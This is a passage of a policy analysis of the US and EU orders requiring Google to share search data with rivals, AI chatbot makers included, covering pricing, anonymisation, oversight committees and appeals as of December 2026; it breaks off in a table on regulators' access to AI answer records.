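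| Google Search under the DMA | Investigation, March 2024 | July 2026 | None reported |

The Android row covers an older case on agreements that required phone makers to pre-install Google's apps. In *Google Android* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed a fine of about €4.1 billion, eight years after the Commission imposed the original one.

In 2001 the D.C. Circuit remarked in the Microsoft case that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry". The judges worried that products would change so much before a court ruled that an order against the original conduct might achieve little. AOL had bought Netscape more than three years before the Microsoft decree took effect. ChatGPT is four years old, which is less than the time between the Microsoft lawsuit and the decree.

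Merger review was by far the quickest route, because Google had to settle before it could complete the purchase. The DMA is also faster than the older European cases, mainly because the Commission doesn't have to define a market or prove harm. But its decisions can still be challenged in court, as Google has done with the one on Android assistants. Google has also appealed against the DMA order on search data, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*.

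### Why supplying data is hard to supervise

Microsoft's protocols changed only when Microsoft changed its software, and Microsoft still took years to document them properly, whereas a web index changes constantly. A supplier could send the index late, leave out some pages or omit the signals that make it useful, and the recipient might see only that its answers were slightly worse. Leaving out 1% of a 100-billion-page index would remove a billion pages. The missing pages would matter most for rare questions, where the recipient is least likely to notice.

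A company's failure to comply with a remedy can last a long time even when it is visible to users. In 2009 Microsoft promised the European Commission that it would show European Windows users a screen offering a choice of browsers. An update released in 2011 left the screen out, and about 15 million users didn't see it over 14 months. Anyone setting up an affected computer could have noticed that the screen was missing, but a gap in a data feed would be much harder to spot.

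A technical committee can inspect the supplier's systems directly, as the one in the US Microsoft case did. In its 2004 decision, the European Commission tried to give a trustee similar powers over Microsoft, at Microsoft's expense, but the General Court annulled that part because the Commission could not delegate such powers to an outsider. In the US search case, the District Court for the District of Columbia adopted a technical committee and repeated the warning in Trinko against duties that a court cannot "adequately and reasonably supervise".

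### What behavioural orders leave out

A behavioural order usually covers the products in the case, while the company keeps launching others. The 2017 order protected comparison shopping sites. Flights and hotels were not covered until the DMA, and the July decision left out AI answers.

It also leaves the owner's incentives in place. After each order Google still earned money by sending people to its own services, so someone had to keep checking its designs. Fines have not clearly changed this. The Commission has fined Google in several cases since 2017, including €2.95 billion for favouring its own advertising technology, as Loyens & Loeff's *Formal investigation and alleged anti-competitive practices* (2025) notes. It took repeat infringements into account when it set the July 2026 fines.

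There is also no obvious way to design equal treatment. CER, which represents European railways and so has a stake in how Google shows train tickets, complained in its *Joint Industry Statement* (2026) that the July decision left open how compliance would work in practice. Equal treatment is harder to design for AI answers, since an answer may have room for only one service.

Breaking up an integrated firm would change its incentives, but courts have little experience of breaking up software companies. The D.C. Circuit warned that structural remedies have their own problems in a market that keeps changing. Separating an assistant from a search engine would also lose the design benefits of owning both.

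### The evidence that remedies opened markets

The U.S. Department of Justice believes the Microsoft decree worked. Its *Justice Department Tells Court That Microsoft Settlement Promotes Competition and Consumer Choice* (2007) cites the growth of the Firefox, Opera and Safari browsers, the popularity of iTunes and Flash, and decisions by Dell and Lenovo to sell some computers with Linux. Its *Microsoft Antitrust Final Judgment Expires May 12* (2011) adds that the decree helped create the conditions for cloud computing and mobile devices to challenge Windows.

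Microsoft's offence was blocking threats to its monopoly, and the decree aimed to let such threats develop. Critics point out that Windows still ran about 90% of personal computers when the decree ended, but this is a poor measure of failure because the decree was never meant to cut Windows' share. Bert Foer, president of the American Antitrust Institute, called the remedy a "slap on the wrist", according to the law firm Wells Drew.

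Browsers are a fairer test, and they did become more competitive, but it is difficult to say how much the decree contributed. Internet Explorer still had more than 90% of browser use in 2004, two years into the decree, and people could download Firefox without help from PC makers. GeekWire noted that people often blame Microsoft's missteps for its decline, and the iPhone would probably have challenged Windows under any settlement.

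The evidence is stronger where a remedy changed a particular decision. Samba's developers got the documentation they had been asking for and built a product with it, and flight websites kept access to QPX after Google became a competitor. Google benefited from the Microsoft decree in 2007. It had complained that Windows Vista favoured Microsoft's program for searching the files on a computer, and within months Microsoft agreed to let users and PC makers choose a different default. Google closed its own desktop search program four years later, as people moved their files online.

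## The United States order that Google share search data

The US order against Google requires it to give rivals some of the data behind its search engine and to license its search results to them. Judge Mehta signed the order on 5 December 2025. It took effect on 3 February 2026 and lasts six years, unless the court extends it or ends it early. An earlier decree, from 2002, required Microsoft, a monopolist, to document its software for rivals.

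Under the final judgment of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, only qualified competitors receive these benefits. The Department of Justice and the states that sued certify these competitors, which can include AI companies.

### What Google must supply

| What Google supplies | How often | Price | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of the pages in its web index | Once | Marginal cost | No page text, popularity or quality scores |
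| User data behind Glue and RankEmbed | At least twice | Marginal cost | US users only; privacy treatment first |
| Live search results | Per query, for five years | No worse than other licensees get | 40% of US queries in the first year, then less |
| Search ads | Per query, for five years | No worse than other licensees get | US queries from human users |

The list that Google must share covers every page in the index it uses for ordinary web search. For each page, Google must give the address, an identifier, a mark showing which pages it treats as duplicates, the times when it first saw and last crawled the page, a spam score and a flag for the type of device. Recipients pay the marginal cost, which is the extra cost of producing the data for one more recipient, so they don't pay for the years of crawling that produced the list.

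The user data are the clicks and other records that Google uses to build and run its Glue and RankEmbed models. Google does not have to share the models, its algorithms or its ranking signals. The court will decide how many batches of data recipients get, partly based on how useful the data remain after privacy treatment.

A licence covers both kinds of data. A recipient may not share or sell them without permission from the court or its technical committee. It may use them only to serve people through a search engine, search ads or an AI product that Google doesn't own. Google wanted to limit this use to serving people in the United States, but Mehta dropped the limit because a company that runs one system worldwide would have had to build a second one.

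A company that receives Google's data may still sell its own search results, even if the data improved them, according to the December opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. If Brave qualified, for example, Claude's answers could improve without Anthropic applying for the data.

Recipients can probably also use the data to train AI models, although the judgment doesn't mention training. The enforcers worried that the words "serving users" would let recipients show better results but not improve their algorithms. Mehta rejected that reading and wrote that recipients may improve algorithms and products as long as the end purpose is a competitive product in the markets the order covers. That would allow a company to train a ranking model on the click records, and apparently a language model for a general assistant too.

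The rule for Google's live search results is stricter. Google's lawyers said recipients should not use them to train language models, and Mehta agreed that the judgment doesn't permit it.

### Licensing Google's results

Mehta ordered Google to license its results because competitors will need time to build good search engines, even with the data. A competitor sends a query and gets back Google's ranked web results, along with spelling corrections and the map, video, image and knowledge-panel content that Google already supplies to other licensees. Each licence runs for five years from signing, even if the judgment expires first. Google wanted all licences to end with the judgment, which DuckDuckGo said would let Google stall negotiations until the judgment expired.

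The enforcers had asked for marginal-cost pricing here too. Mehta refused because very cheap results from Google could harm other companies that sell search results and discourage new ones. Google must instead offer terms at least as good as any other licensee gets. Google objected that it sometimes sells results below cost to customers who also show its ads. Mehta thought few competitors would take the results without the ads, since search engines depend on advertising revenue. But an assistant funded by subscriptions might well want only the results, so Google's objection is stronger for AI companies.

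In the first year, a competitor can use Google's results for up to 40% of its US queries, and it chooses which ones. This cap then falls over five years, at a pace the court has yet to set, to give competitors a reason to build their own search. The starting cap is twice the share of ChatGPT's queries, 20%, that OpenAI considered hardest for its own index.

Assistants could have more trouble with the limit on where queries come from, which must be human users in the United States. Google need not answer "synthetic queries", a term the judgment doesn't define. If the term includes searches that ChatGPT writes from a person's question, the licence is of little use to an assistant, but if it covers only searches with no person behind them, the limit hardly matters.

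The terms on display and privacy are generous to licensees. Google wanted to make them show results much as it does. Mehta refused, partly because OpenAI had said it didn't want to recreate a page of ten blue links. Google may restrict use and display only as far as its least restrictive existing licence does, which probably leaves room for grounding. It also can't use licensees' queries for its own products beyond the most limited use that its current licences permit. Customers of Microsoft's Web IQ, by contrast, normally have to report which citations their users acted on.

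### How AI products came under the order

The enforcers sued over search engines, and Mehta extended the order to AI because he feared that Google would repeat its conduct there. The enforcers and Google disagreed about how to define an AI product. The enforcers' definition covered anything that uses generative AI, which would have included features of Gmail and Google Photos. Google proposed several narrow terms that could have excluded some of its own products.

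Mehta started from the enforcers' definition of a generative AI product and added a condition from Google's. A product qualifies if one of its main functions is answering questions on a wide variety of topics using a broad range of public information. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini clearly qualify, but a program that only generates images probably doesn't.

The definition restricts Google as well as helping its rivals. Google can't require phone makers to install Gemini to get its app store or any other Google app, and its contracts for distributing Gemini must end within a year. Google wanted to keep the right to tie Gemini to Maps and YouTube, arguing that it had no market power in AI assistants and that Microsoft did something similar with Copilot. Mehta saw no evidence that Microsoft did this, and said the purpose was to let others compete, not to keep Google level with them. The rules also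 cover Google DeepMind, because Mehta didn't want Google to avoid them through its parent company's corporate structure.

To qualify for the data, a company needs a plan to invest and compete "in or with" the markets for search engines or search ads. The word "with" matters to AI companies because an assistant can take users from Google Search without being a search engine. Mehta named OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo among the companies that should have no trouble staying certified.

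### Certification and the technical committee

Besides the plan, an applicant must meet data security standards, accept regular security and privacy audits, and pose no risk to US national security. It must apply for recertification every year. The enforcers called this red tape and preferred audits. Mehta sided with Google because a company that had given up competing might misuse people's search records before an audit could detect it.

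A five-member technical committee advises the enforcers on most of these decisions. The Department of Justice, the group of states led by Colorado, and Google each chose one member, and those three chose the other two. The first three were Tammy Savage, Gerry Campbell and John Abowd, according to MLex's *US judge signs off on committee overseeing Google search monopolization remedies* (2026). The others are Dirk Bergemann, a professor at Yale, and CJ Saretto, an executive at the technology company Axiom, according to Courthouse News's *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*.

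The committee can interview Google's staff, copy documents and get reasonable access to any system that Google's employees can use. It can also study and interact with Google's source code and algorithms under a confidentiality agreement. Google pays for all of this. Competitors can send complaints to the committee. The committee must tell the enforcers at once if it suspects that Google is breaking or circumventing the order.

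The committee can see much more than any outside researcher, but the public will learn little from it directly because members may not make public statements about their work and their reports are confidential. The committee may use its access only to do its job, and Mehta left the grounding service that Gemini uses out of the data-sharing remedies, so the committee has little reason to examine how much that service improves Gemini's answers.

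Google may object in court to any recommendation on what the judgment means or requires. The two sides assured Mehta that they would bring him only the most important conflicts. He wrote that he was "skeptical" but granted the right to object.

### One applicant's path to the data

A start-up that runs an assistant on its own small index might apply for Google's data to answer questions about cancelled flights better. Its application would describe the products it plans to build, which Google would like to know. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) of 29 May lets Google see such a plan only if Google believes in good faith that it needs the plan to decide whether to object. The states led by Colorado wanted to keep these plans even from Google's outside lawyers unless Judge Mehta ordered otherwise, but he thought that went too far. Because Google could see their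 plans, some companies may leave their best ideas out of their applications, or not apply.

If the enforcers certify the start-up in January 2027, Google must send the list of pages within 30 days. The list will probably include airport and airline pages that the start-up did not know about. But it contains only addresses, not text, so the start-up must fetch each page itself, and some sites that allow Googlebot will block the start-up's crawler.

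The start-up also has to work out which pages to visit often. Mehta expected recipients to learn this from the list, but Tech Policy Press' *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect*, a commentary from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, points out that the time of the last visit shows how recently Google visited a page, not how often. If Google crawled 100 billion pages once a month each, it would visit about 23 million of them in any ten minutes. The start-up gets only one list, on which a departures page that Google visits every ten minutes would look the same as those 23 million. A second list would separate them.

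The timestamps help the start-up rule pages out, since a page that Google last visited three weeks ago is clearly not one it checks every hour. They are less useful for picking the right pages. The popularity and quality signals that the enforcers wanted would have helped with that, but Mehta removed them from the order.

The user data take longer to share because the enforcers first have to choose privacy safeguards, and Google then has up to six months to build them. If the enforcers chose the safeguards in January 2027, Google could take until July, about 17 months into a 72-month order.

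Privacy safeguards may reduce the data's value to the start-up more than anything else. Searches that only a few people make are the most likely to identify someone, so a cautious method will remove or blur many of them. In the Cliqz experiment, click data helped most with those same searches. Nobody can estimate the loss until the safeguards are public.

The remaining data will keep some of its value over time. If the records show that people who search for cancellations at a small airport click the airport's own page, that will probably still be true a year later. The start-up could use many such examples to train a ranking model. But old clicks can't help with a storm, strike or new airline that appears after the last batch, and Google has said that 15% of the queries it receives each day are new. The judgment doesn't specify what period each batch must cover.

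The licence for live results is therefore more useful than either dataset for answering a question about this morning's cancellations. A start-up with 10 million US queries a year could send Google 4 million of them in the first year, if its assistant's searches count as searches by people. It would then have to replace Google's results with its own as the cap fell.

### Objections from Google and its critics

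Google's objections concern privacy, security and free riding. In January 2026, Mulholland (2026) wrote for Google in *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* that sharing would put Americans' privacy at risk and discourage competitors from building their own products. Google also warned the court that a recipient might sell the data for a quick profit or become a copy of Google under another name.

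The privacy objection is the strongest because nobody can take search records back after a leak. Mehta wrote that even data treated to protect privacy would probably contain highly sensitive information about individuals, and he adopted Google's proposals for a licence and yearly recertification. To address free riding, he relied on the falling cap on licensed results and a ban on passing them on to other companies. A list of addresses also leaves most of the expensive work to the recipient, so a company that received one would probably still have to invest.

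The critics think these protections have gone too far. The Knight-Georgetown commentary argues that a single list and an occasional batch of user data will do little to close the gap in quality, because most of the expense lies in deciding which pages to crawl and then crawling them. Mehta replied that a recipient can use one list to build an index and then keep it up to date by itself. More frequent and more detailed data would help rivals more, but would also make it easier for them to rely on Google.

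The enforcers had also asked Mehta to make Google sell Chrome. He found that they had "overreached", because Google hadn't used the browser to impose its illegal restraints, according to NTD's *Federal Judge Orders Google to Share Data With Search Competitors*.

Google may also keep paying to be the default search engine, though not for exclusive deals. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*, Mehta reasoned that without the payments, phone makers and browser developers might innovate less, small browsers might struggle and phones might cost more. He also expected AI companies to put pressure on Google, and said he could reconsider the payments if competition didn't recover.

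The critics have some experimental support on this point. In simulations by Allcott and colleagues, making Bing the default for two weeks gained it far more users than giving it Google's data did. An AI company that already has users may gain more from better retrieval than Bing would. But a company with good data gains little from the order if it can't reach users, and the default payments help determine which companies can.

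### The position in December 2026

Implementing the order has been slow. The first three committee members did not fully start work until 30 March 2026, nearly four months after the judgment. The enforcers wanted full-time roles with pay comparable to that of senior Silicon Valley executives, according to PYMNTS. Google reportedly suggested part-time roles, according to Tech Policy Press' *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*.

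The US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (4 May 2026) gives the fullest public account. Google had sent its first draft of the source-code agreement on 14 April, but nobody had signed it. On 2 April the enforcers had passed on the committee's request for security advice and an interview with a knowledgeable employee, and a month later Google had provided neither. The contract rules had applied since February, and the enforcers were reviewing a recent agreement between Google and an unnamed company.

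According to the report, competitors would get data and search results in late autumn 2026 or early winter 2027 at the earliest. Several companies had already asked how to apply. The early end of that range looks optimistic, because the two sides were still negotiating the terms for the committee's staff in August, according to a Department of Justice filing. As of early December, no one has publicly confirmed that any company has qualified or that Google has shared any data. Google is especially unlikely to have handed over user data, given the six-month allowance for building privacy safeguards.

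The disagreements have continued. At a June hearing, Mehta said Google deserved more information about the committee, according to May (2026), *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee*. In October, Google told the court that the enforcers were trying to impose unreasonable measures that went beyond the remedies order, Law360 reported in *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

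Google also asked to pause the data sharing while it appeals. It said it would comply with the rest of the order, except for the requirement to provide search results and ads. Mehta denied the request on 7 May because the sharing was still months away and Google couldn't yet show that it would suffer irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). Google may ask again once the details are settled. Public Knowledge's *Google Wants To Hit Pause on Search Remedies* had warned that during a long pause Google might lock up the distribution of AI products as it had locked up search.

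Both sides have appealed to the D.C. Circuit. Google wants the court to overturn the finding that it broke the law, which would remove the basis for the whole order. It argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The enforcers want the court to uphold that finding but reverse the decision that lets Google keep paying Apple and others to be the default. The states told the court that Google can otherwise buy future defaults "with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as Law360 reported in *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

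The two sides jointly asked for argument as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Even if the court hears argument then, it would probably not decide before 2027, when the first competitors may already be receiving data. If Google then won, the court could cancel future batches of data, but it would be much harder to undo what recipients had already learned from earlier batches.

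## The European Union order that Google share search data

The European order gives competitors much more detail than the American one about what people searched for and clicked, but no list of indexed pages and no live results. It is based on Article 6(11) of the DMA, which requires a gatekeeper with a search engine to give rival search engines its ranking, query, click and view data on fair terms, after anonymising users' personal data. The rule has applied to Google since 7 March 2024, but almost nobody used it for more than two years.

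### The data Google offered first

Google opened a licensing programme the day before the obligation took effect, according to PPC Land's account of the Commission's reasoning. Once a quarter, licensees could download a file that listed queries with the country, device type, results, their average rank, and the numbers of views and clicks. The data were on average 4.5 months old when licensees received them.

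Google released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. In the figures for each result, Google left out the type of device and, if necessary, the country if fewer than five signed-in users had seen the result in that country on that type of device that quarter.

Most distinct queries fail a 30-user test because people word their searches differently. Over 13 months, 80% to 90% of them come from a single user. Google's two rules therefore removed 90–100% of distinct queries but only 30–40% of all searches, since many people type the popular queries. The remaining queries were mostly common ones, for which extra click data hardly improved results in the Cliqz experiment.

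The price was also high. A company with European search revenue between €50 million and €500 million would have paid about €3.3 million for each full quarterly file, or about €13 million a year. That is more than the $10 million Perplexity spent building its index. Google also excluded AI chatbots from the programme. Google ended up with one licensee, which bought only a small sample.

### What the July decision requires

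After two years of talks, the Commission opened proceedings in January 2026 to set the terms itself. It adopted them on 16 July, together with the decision on Android assistants.

Google must share the data it collects to improve its own search engine, except what anonymisation removes. The new dataset has a record for each search, instead of the totals in the old file. Each record shows the query as the user typed it and as Google corrected it, the language, the region and the type of device. It lists the web addresses on the results page and their positions. It also shows which results the user clicked and in what order, how long they hovered, and how soon they came back to the results page. A rival can therefore distinguish pages that satisfied people from pages they left after three seconds, which was not possible with the old click counts.

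Google must share data on how users interacted with ads, but not the addresses the ads led to. The data also cover AI Overviews and AI Mode, but not the Gemini app. The Commission considers Gemini an entry point to Google Search, but left the terms for sharing Gemini's data to later talks.

Google must deliver the records in daily batches, no sooner than seven days after each search. Subject to that delay, it must share them as quickly as it uses such data itself, where technically feasible. The European Commission had first proposed daily sharing without the delay. Each recipient can have access for up to five years. The Commission describes the delay and the five-year limit as incentives for recipients to develop their own technology.

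Google argued that AI chatbots are virtual assistants and not search engines, partly because, it said, people can't use them to find a particular website. The Commission disagreed, reasoning that a chatbot's search component crawls, indexes, retrieves and ranks pages like any other search engine, and that chatbots can link to particular sites.

An applicant needs an average of at least 50,000 monthly search users in the EU over the past year. It must also have offered search there for two consecutive years, or be less than two years old with more than €50 million in investment. These rules exclude AI companies that are at least two years old but have offered search in the EU for less than two years. Anthropic is too old to count as a newcomer, and Claude gained web search in 2025, so if the two years run from that point, the company can't qualify before 2027.

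Google checks applicants against these criteria. It can also refuse a company that is under EU sanctions, or one controlled by a country that poses a serious cyber security or data protection risk. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* calls it wholly inappropriate to let Google decide whether a country poses such a risk, a judgement that public authorities normally make with the help of intelligence and diplomacy.

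The price of the data covers the extra cost of preparing, storing and sending it, plus a return no higher than Google's cost of capital. Google wanted a price based on the data's value, which it internally estimated at as much as $20–25 billion. Recipients share the common set-up costs equally, so each pays less when there are more of them. If set-up cost €10 million, for example, five recipients would owe €2 million each and twenty would owe €500,000 each. Google may sometimes add a profit margin for very large companies such as Microsoft, but never for small and medium-sized ones.

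### How Google must anonymise a search

The Commission interprets Article 6(11) as protecting the person who searches, not the people they search for. If someone looks up the footballer Kylian Mbappé, his name can stay in the data, but a recipient must not be able to work out who typed it. Google's old method tried to remove all personal data from the text of queries, which is one reason so little of the data was left.

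Google first removes identifiers such as account names, IP addresses and device IDs. It also removes the time of each search, but not the day, and shares the records in random order. Someone with another log of the same person's activity could use the times to match the two. Wolters Kluwer cites researchers who identified people in a supposedly anonymous set of Netflix ratings by comparing its dates with those of public reviews on IMDb.

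Google then drops queries that contain rare terms. Every month it takes 13 months of queries from signed-in European users and splits them into words. Software picks out names, addresses, phone numbers and bank account numbers, and treats each as one term. A term goes on an approved list for five years if more than 50 of those users have included it in a query. If a query contains any term that isn't on the list, Google drops the whole record. For example, Google drops a query containing "John Doe" unless the full name is on the list, even if "John" and "Doe" are each common.

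Very long queries go too. For each language, Google works out the length below which 95% of unique queries fall and removes anything longer.

Google next checks the size of the group that helps conceal each searcher's identity. It counts the signed-in users who searched on the same day, in the same language and region, and on the same type of device. If there are fewer than 1,000, it replaces the region in the record with the country. If there are still fewer than 1,000, it deletes the record. The regions have roughly 150,000 to 800,000 inhabitants, and the Commission expects 95% of users to be in groups of at least 29,000.

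This is k-anonymity with k set at 1,000, but it covers only the language, region and device. It doesn't cover the words of the query, so a search that only one person ever made can still reach a recipient.

Google can link a user's searches only in short chains of up to three, for instance when someone clicks a spelling suggestion or adds a word to the previous query. These chains help a search engine learn how people rephrase a question.

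According to the Commission, the rule on rare terms removes 10–20% of unique queries. Raising the threshold from 50 users to 100 would increase that share by less than ten percentage points.

### A query typed by 12 people

Suppose fog closes Innsbruck airport, and 12 people search for "innsbruck airport cancelled flights fog" that day. Nobody else types those exact words all year. Under the old rules, Google withholds the query from licensees because fewer than 30 people typed it.

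Under the new rules, the text passes because the query is short and far more than 50 people have used each of its five words. The number 12 doesn't matter. Google then checks the group around each searcher. The group sizes in this table are invented.

| People | Region and device | Signed-in users in the group that day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Innsbruck, phone | 6,000 | Google shares the record with the region |
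| 2 | Innsbruck, tablet | 300, but 1,800 in all of Austria | Google shares the record with only the country |
| 1 | Luxembourg, tablet | 700 in the whole country | Google deletes the record |

A recipient would get 11 of the 12 records. Those records might show that eight people clicked the airport's departures page and stayed there, while three opened a news article and came straight back to the results. If one of the 12 had added a booking code, Google would have dropped that person's record.

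In May, Google proposed replacing each rare query with the most similar common one. In the Commission's example, "bus from dundrum to red cow" became "dundrum to red cow", which had a similarity score of 0.97 but omitted the bus. The Innsbruck query might have become "innsbruck airport flights", which omits the cancellations and fog. The Commission calculated that, over 13 months, fewer than 10% of unique queries would have kept their original wording.

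The new method handles brand-new terms less well. Google updates the approved list once a month, so if an airline launches under an invented name, searches for it may stay out of the data for weeks. By the time they appear, many people will have found the airline's page without help from a rival.

### What a chatbot can gain

Recipients may not train general-purpose AI models on the data. The ban covers the language model that writes a chatbot's answers, so recipients can't legally use the data to improve that model's general knowledge, reasoning or coding. They also may not use the data for advertising or consumer profiles, or to copy Google's results systematically.

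A chatbot company can still use the data to improve retrieval. It can train a ranking model on the click records so that its search component puts the departures page above the news article. It can also look for addresses that Google's users click but its own index lacks. Google's records would reveal some of the hard-to-find sources that OpenAI described at the US hearing, though OpenAI would have to crawl the pages itself, and some sites would refuse to allow it.

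The company can also learn how people rephrase failed searches. Chatbot conversations tend to be wordier than web searches, so the length limit will remove many of the most chat-like queries. For AI Mode, Google shares only the first query of a session. Losing the missing queries may not matter much, because chatbots turn a user's question into short search queries.

Because of the seven-day delay, a chatbot cannot use the data to answer a question about this morning's flight cancellations, but it can use the data to learn where to look the next time fog closes the airport.

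Recipients must also delete each shared record after 13 months and keep the data in a separate computing environment, where they can't combine it with their own records. An engine with its own click logs would probably have to train on the two sources separately, which is clumsier than training on both together.

The ban on training may be hard to apply in borderline cases. A company could adapt a copy of its general model so that it only writes search queries. That looks like a search improvement, and according to PPC Land the rules allow recipients to adapt ranking, retrieval and chatbot models, provided they first test that the models don't reproduce the data in ways that could identify users. If the company later reused parts of the adapted model in its main assistant, enforcing the ban would depend on an auditor noticing.

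The Commission wrote that Google's chatbots are better than ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's assistant at finding web content because of Google's search data. The US plaintiffs failed to prove much the same claim. PPC Land's account mentions no measurement supporting the Commission's claim, and the DMA didn't require one. From 2027 it may be possible to see whether rivals get better at finding web content once they have the data. A large improvement would support the Commission's claim, but a small one would be harder to interpret because rivals get less data than Google uses and get it later.

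### Google's objections and the privacy tests

Google says the data must be fully anonymised before they leave its systems, and that a contract can't make up for data that still allow identification. Its strongest practical point is that the recipients are search engines whose own logs cover many of the same people. It also argues that common words can identify someone in combination. For example, a village, a profession and an illness may all be on the approved list but together describe one person.

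In April, Google told journalists that its security team had tested the draft rules and linked queries, including some about pregnancy, to named users in less than two hours. The draft set the minimum group at 50 users instead of 1,000 and included the time of each search. Google continued testing until June with 10 to 15 engineers, outside experts and a great deal of computing power.

The Commission replied that Google had picked worst cases and tested without the security controls that recipients must have. It accepts that the risk is serious if an attacker can, with reasonable reliability, find a chosen person's records, name the author of a random record, or identify large numbers of people by simple methods. In its view, Google had shown none of these. This is a fair answer about the size of the risk, but it wouldn't help someone whose search was one of the worst cases.

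Two outside experts ran the Commission's own tests. They tried to link the scattered records of one person's searches, because a long search history can reveal who someone is. In 2006, AOL published search logs under code numbers, and reporters identified users by reading all the searches under one number. In one experiment, a language model proposed 30,000 sets of searches that might each have come from one person. The experts examined the five most sensitive sets, and none directly identified anyone. In another experiment, with 1,000 queries to choose from, the experts' method correctly linked searches on similar topics as little as 10% of the time and did little better than guessing on unrelated ones.

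These results are encouraging, but five sets is a small sample, and Google complained that the tests concentrated on English queries and on searches made on the same day. Google also found that the success rate for very similar queries in a group of 5,000 was about 50%, not the 20% given in the experts' report. The Commission called this a clerical error. Linking near-identical queries does reveal less than linking unrelated ones, since it mostly shows that someone rephrased a question.

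Google ran one test and the Commission commissioned the other, so neither was independent. The recipients will be the main outsiders with access to the full data, and their contracts forbid them from trying to re-identify users. An independent test would therefore probably need the Commission's or Google's cooperation. The Commission has said it may amend the anonymisation rules in response to such a test, and it must review the measures within two years.

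Recipients must encrypt the search data, log every access to it and share it with nobody else. An independent auditor must approve each recipient's controls before the recipient gets any data, check them again within six months, and repeat the check every year.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, partly supports this approach. In draft guidelines written with the Commission, the EDPB (2025) accepted that contracts can complement technical measures. On 5 May, the board's chair, Talus (2026), sent comments on the April draft, asking the Commission to state that technical measures must play a prominent role. The final text does so. Talus also warned that admitting AI chatbots could change how recipients reuse the data and how easily someone could re-identify users. The board said its comments were not a general endorsement and that the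 same measures might not be enough in other cases. It has not endorsed the final rules.

Another objection is that users neither start nor approve this sharing, unlike when they ask a company to transfer their own data. CIPL, a think tank at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, raises it in *A Single Standard for Anonymisation* (2026), and Google makes a similar argument about knowledge and consent. Article 6(11) relies on anonymisation instead of consent, so the strength of the objection depends on how serious the doubts about the anonymisation are.

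The more than 140 responses to the Commission's public consultation are a poor guide to public opinion, because Google had contacted over 60 outside parties about the proposals and confirmed that it had paid several respondents for taking part. The Commission says it judged every response on its merits.

### The deadlines and the court case

Google had until the end of August 2026 to publish a page explaining how to apply and to send the Commission its application form. Schwartz (2026), in *Google European Search Dataset Licensing Program*, reported on 31 August that Google had updated the programme's page with details, so it appears to have published the page on time. Google then had to supply template licences, test samples and cost estimates by September and finish the anonymised dataset by November. It is unclear whether it met either deadline. The price is due by January 2027, when sharing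 is supposed to begin. Rijo (2026), in *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals*, also put the first deliveries in early 2027.

Google has little reason to share the data quickly. It will earn almost nothing from licences priced at cost, and the licensees are its competitors, so it would gain more by delaying the data or making them less useful. Licensees also get no interim access if they and Google disagree about the price. Wolters Kluwer notes that a patent owner, by contrast, usually wants as many paying licensees as possible, so the danger is that it charges too much.

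The Commission's earlier attempts to check Google's data show that supervision can be slow. In March 2025 it asked for one week of Irish search data. It got access in July and found inconsistencies. In September it received a corrected set, but it still considered the accompanying statistics inconsistent.

DuckDuckGo has complained that recipients of the data must pass external audits but Google does not have to. Google reports its own figures on costs and on what its filters remove (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*). The Commission may audit Google's costs, and Google must tell recipients every quarter what share of queries each filter has suppressed. But the recipients can't see the original data, so they can't check those shares.

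Google appealed the order to the EU's General Court in late September. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*, quotes its complaint that it must share "people's private search history without sufficient anonymization". Google also asked the court to suspend the order during the case, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). To get a suspension, Google needs to argue that the sharing could not be undone afterwards, an argument reflected in Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). No ruling on the request had been reported by early December, and the January deadline stands unless the court grants the suspension.

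### The European and American orders compared

A company building its own search engine would probably learn more from the European data, which arrive daily and, by the Commission's figures, keep most of the rare queries. The American licence for live results would be more useful for an assistant that answers questions about today's flights.

| | EU order | US order |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | A duty under the DMA | Remedy for illegal contracts |
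| Click and query data | Daily, at least seven days old | At least two batches |
| List of indexed pages | No | Once |
| Live search results | No | Yes, for a falling share of queries |
| Privacy method | Published; 1,000-user groups | Not yet public |
| Price of data | Extra cost plus a capped return | Marginal cost |
| Training general-purpose AI models | Banned | Apparently allowed with click data, not with live results |
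| Length | Up to five years for each recipient | Six years; result licences run five years from signing |
| Main check on Google | The Commission | Technical committee and enforcers |
| Status in December 2026 | Sharing due in January 2027; Google has sued | No confirmed sharing; both sides have appealed |

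## What regulators can require integrated AI providers to show

The data-sharing orders may help competitors build better assistants, but to find out why an AI product gave someone a harmful answer, a regulator needs the company's own records of that answer. In the EU, the main powers to demand these records come from the AI Act, which covers AI models and the products built on them, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms and search engines. US regulators have fewer powers of this kind.

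### A wrong dose and six records

Suppose a parent in Dublin searches Google for the dose of a children's paracetamol syrup. An AI Overview gives the right volume for a syrup with 120 milligrams per 5 millilitres, but the family has the stronger version, with 250 milligrams per 5 millilitres, so the child gets about twice the intended dose.

Several faults could produce this answer. The web page might confuse the two strengths, or Google might have used a copy made before the site corrected the page. The ranking system might have picked a page about the wrong syrup. The model might have taken the product name from one passage and the volume from another. Or a filter meant to block AI answers about doses might have missed the question. Google holds the records that could show which fault occurred, but if Claude had given the answer using Brave's search results, the records would be split between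 two companies.

| Record | What it could reveal | Holder if Claude had answered | Who can demand it from Google in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
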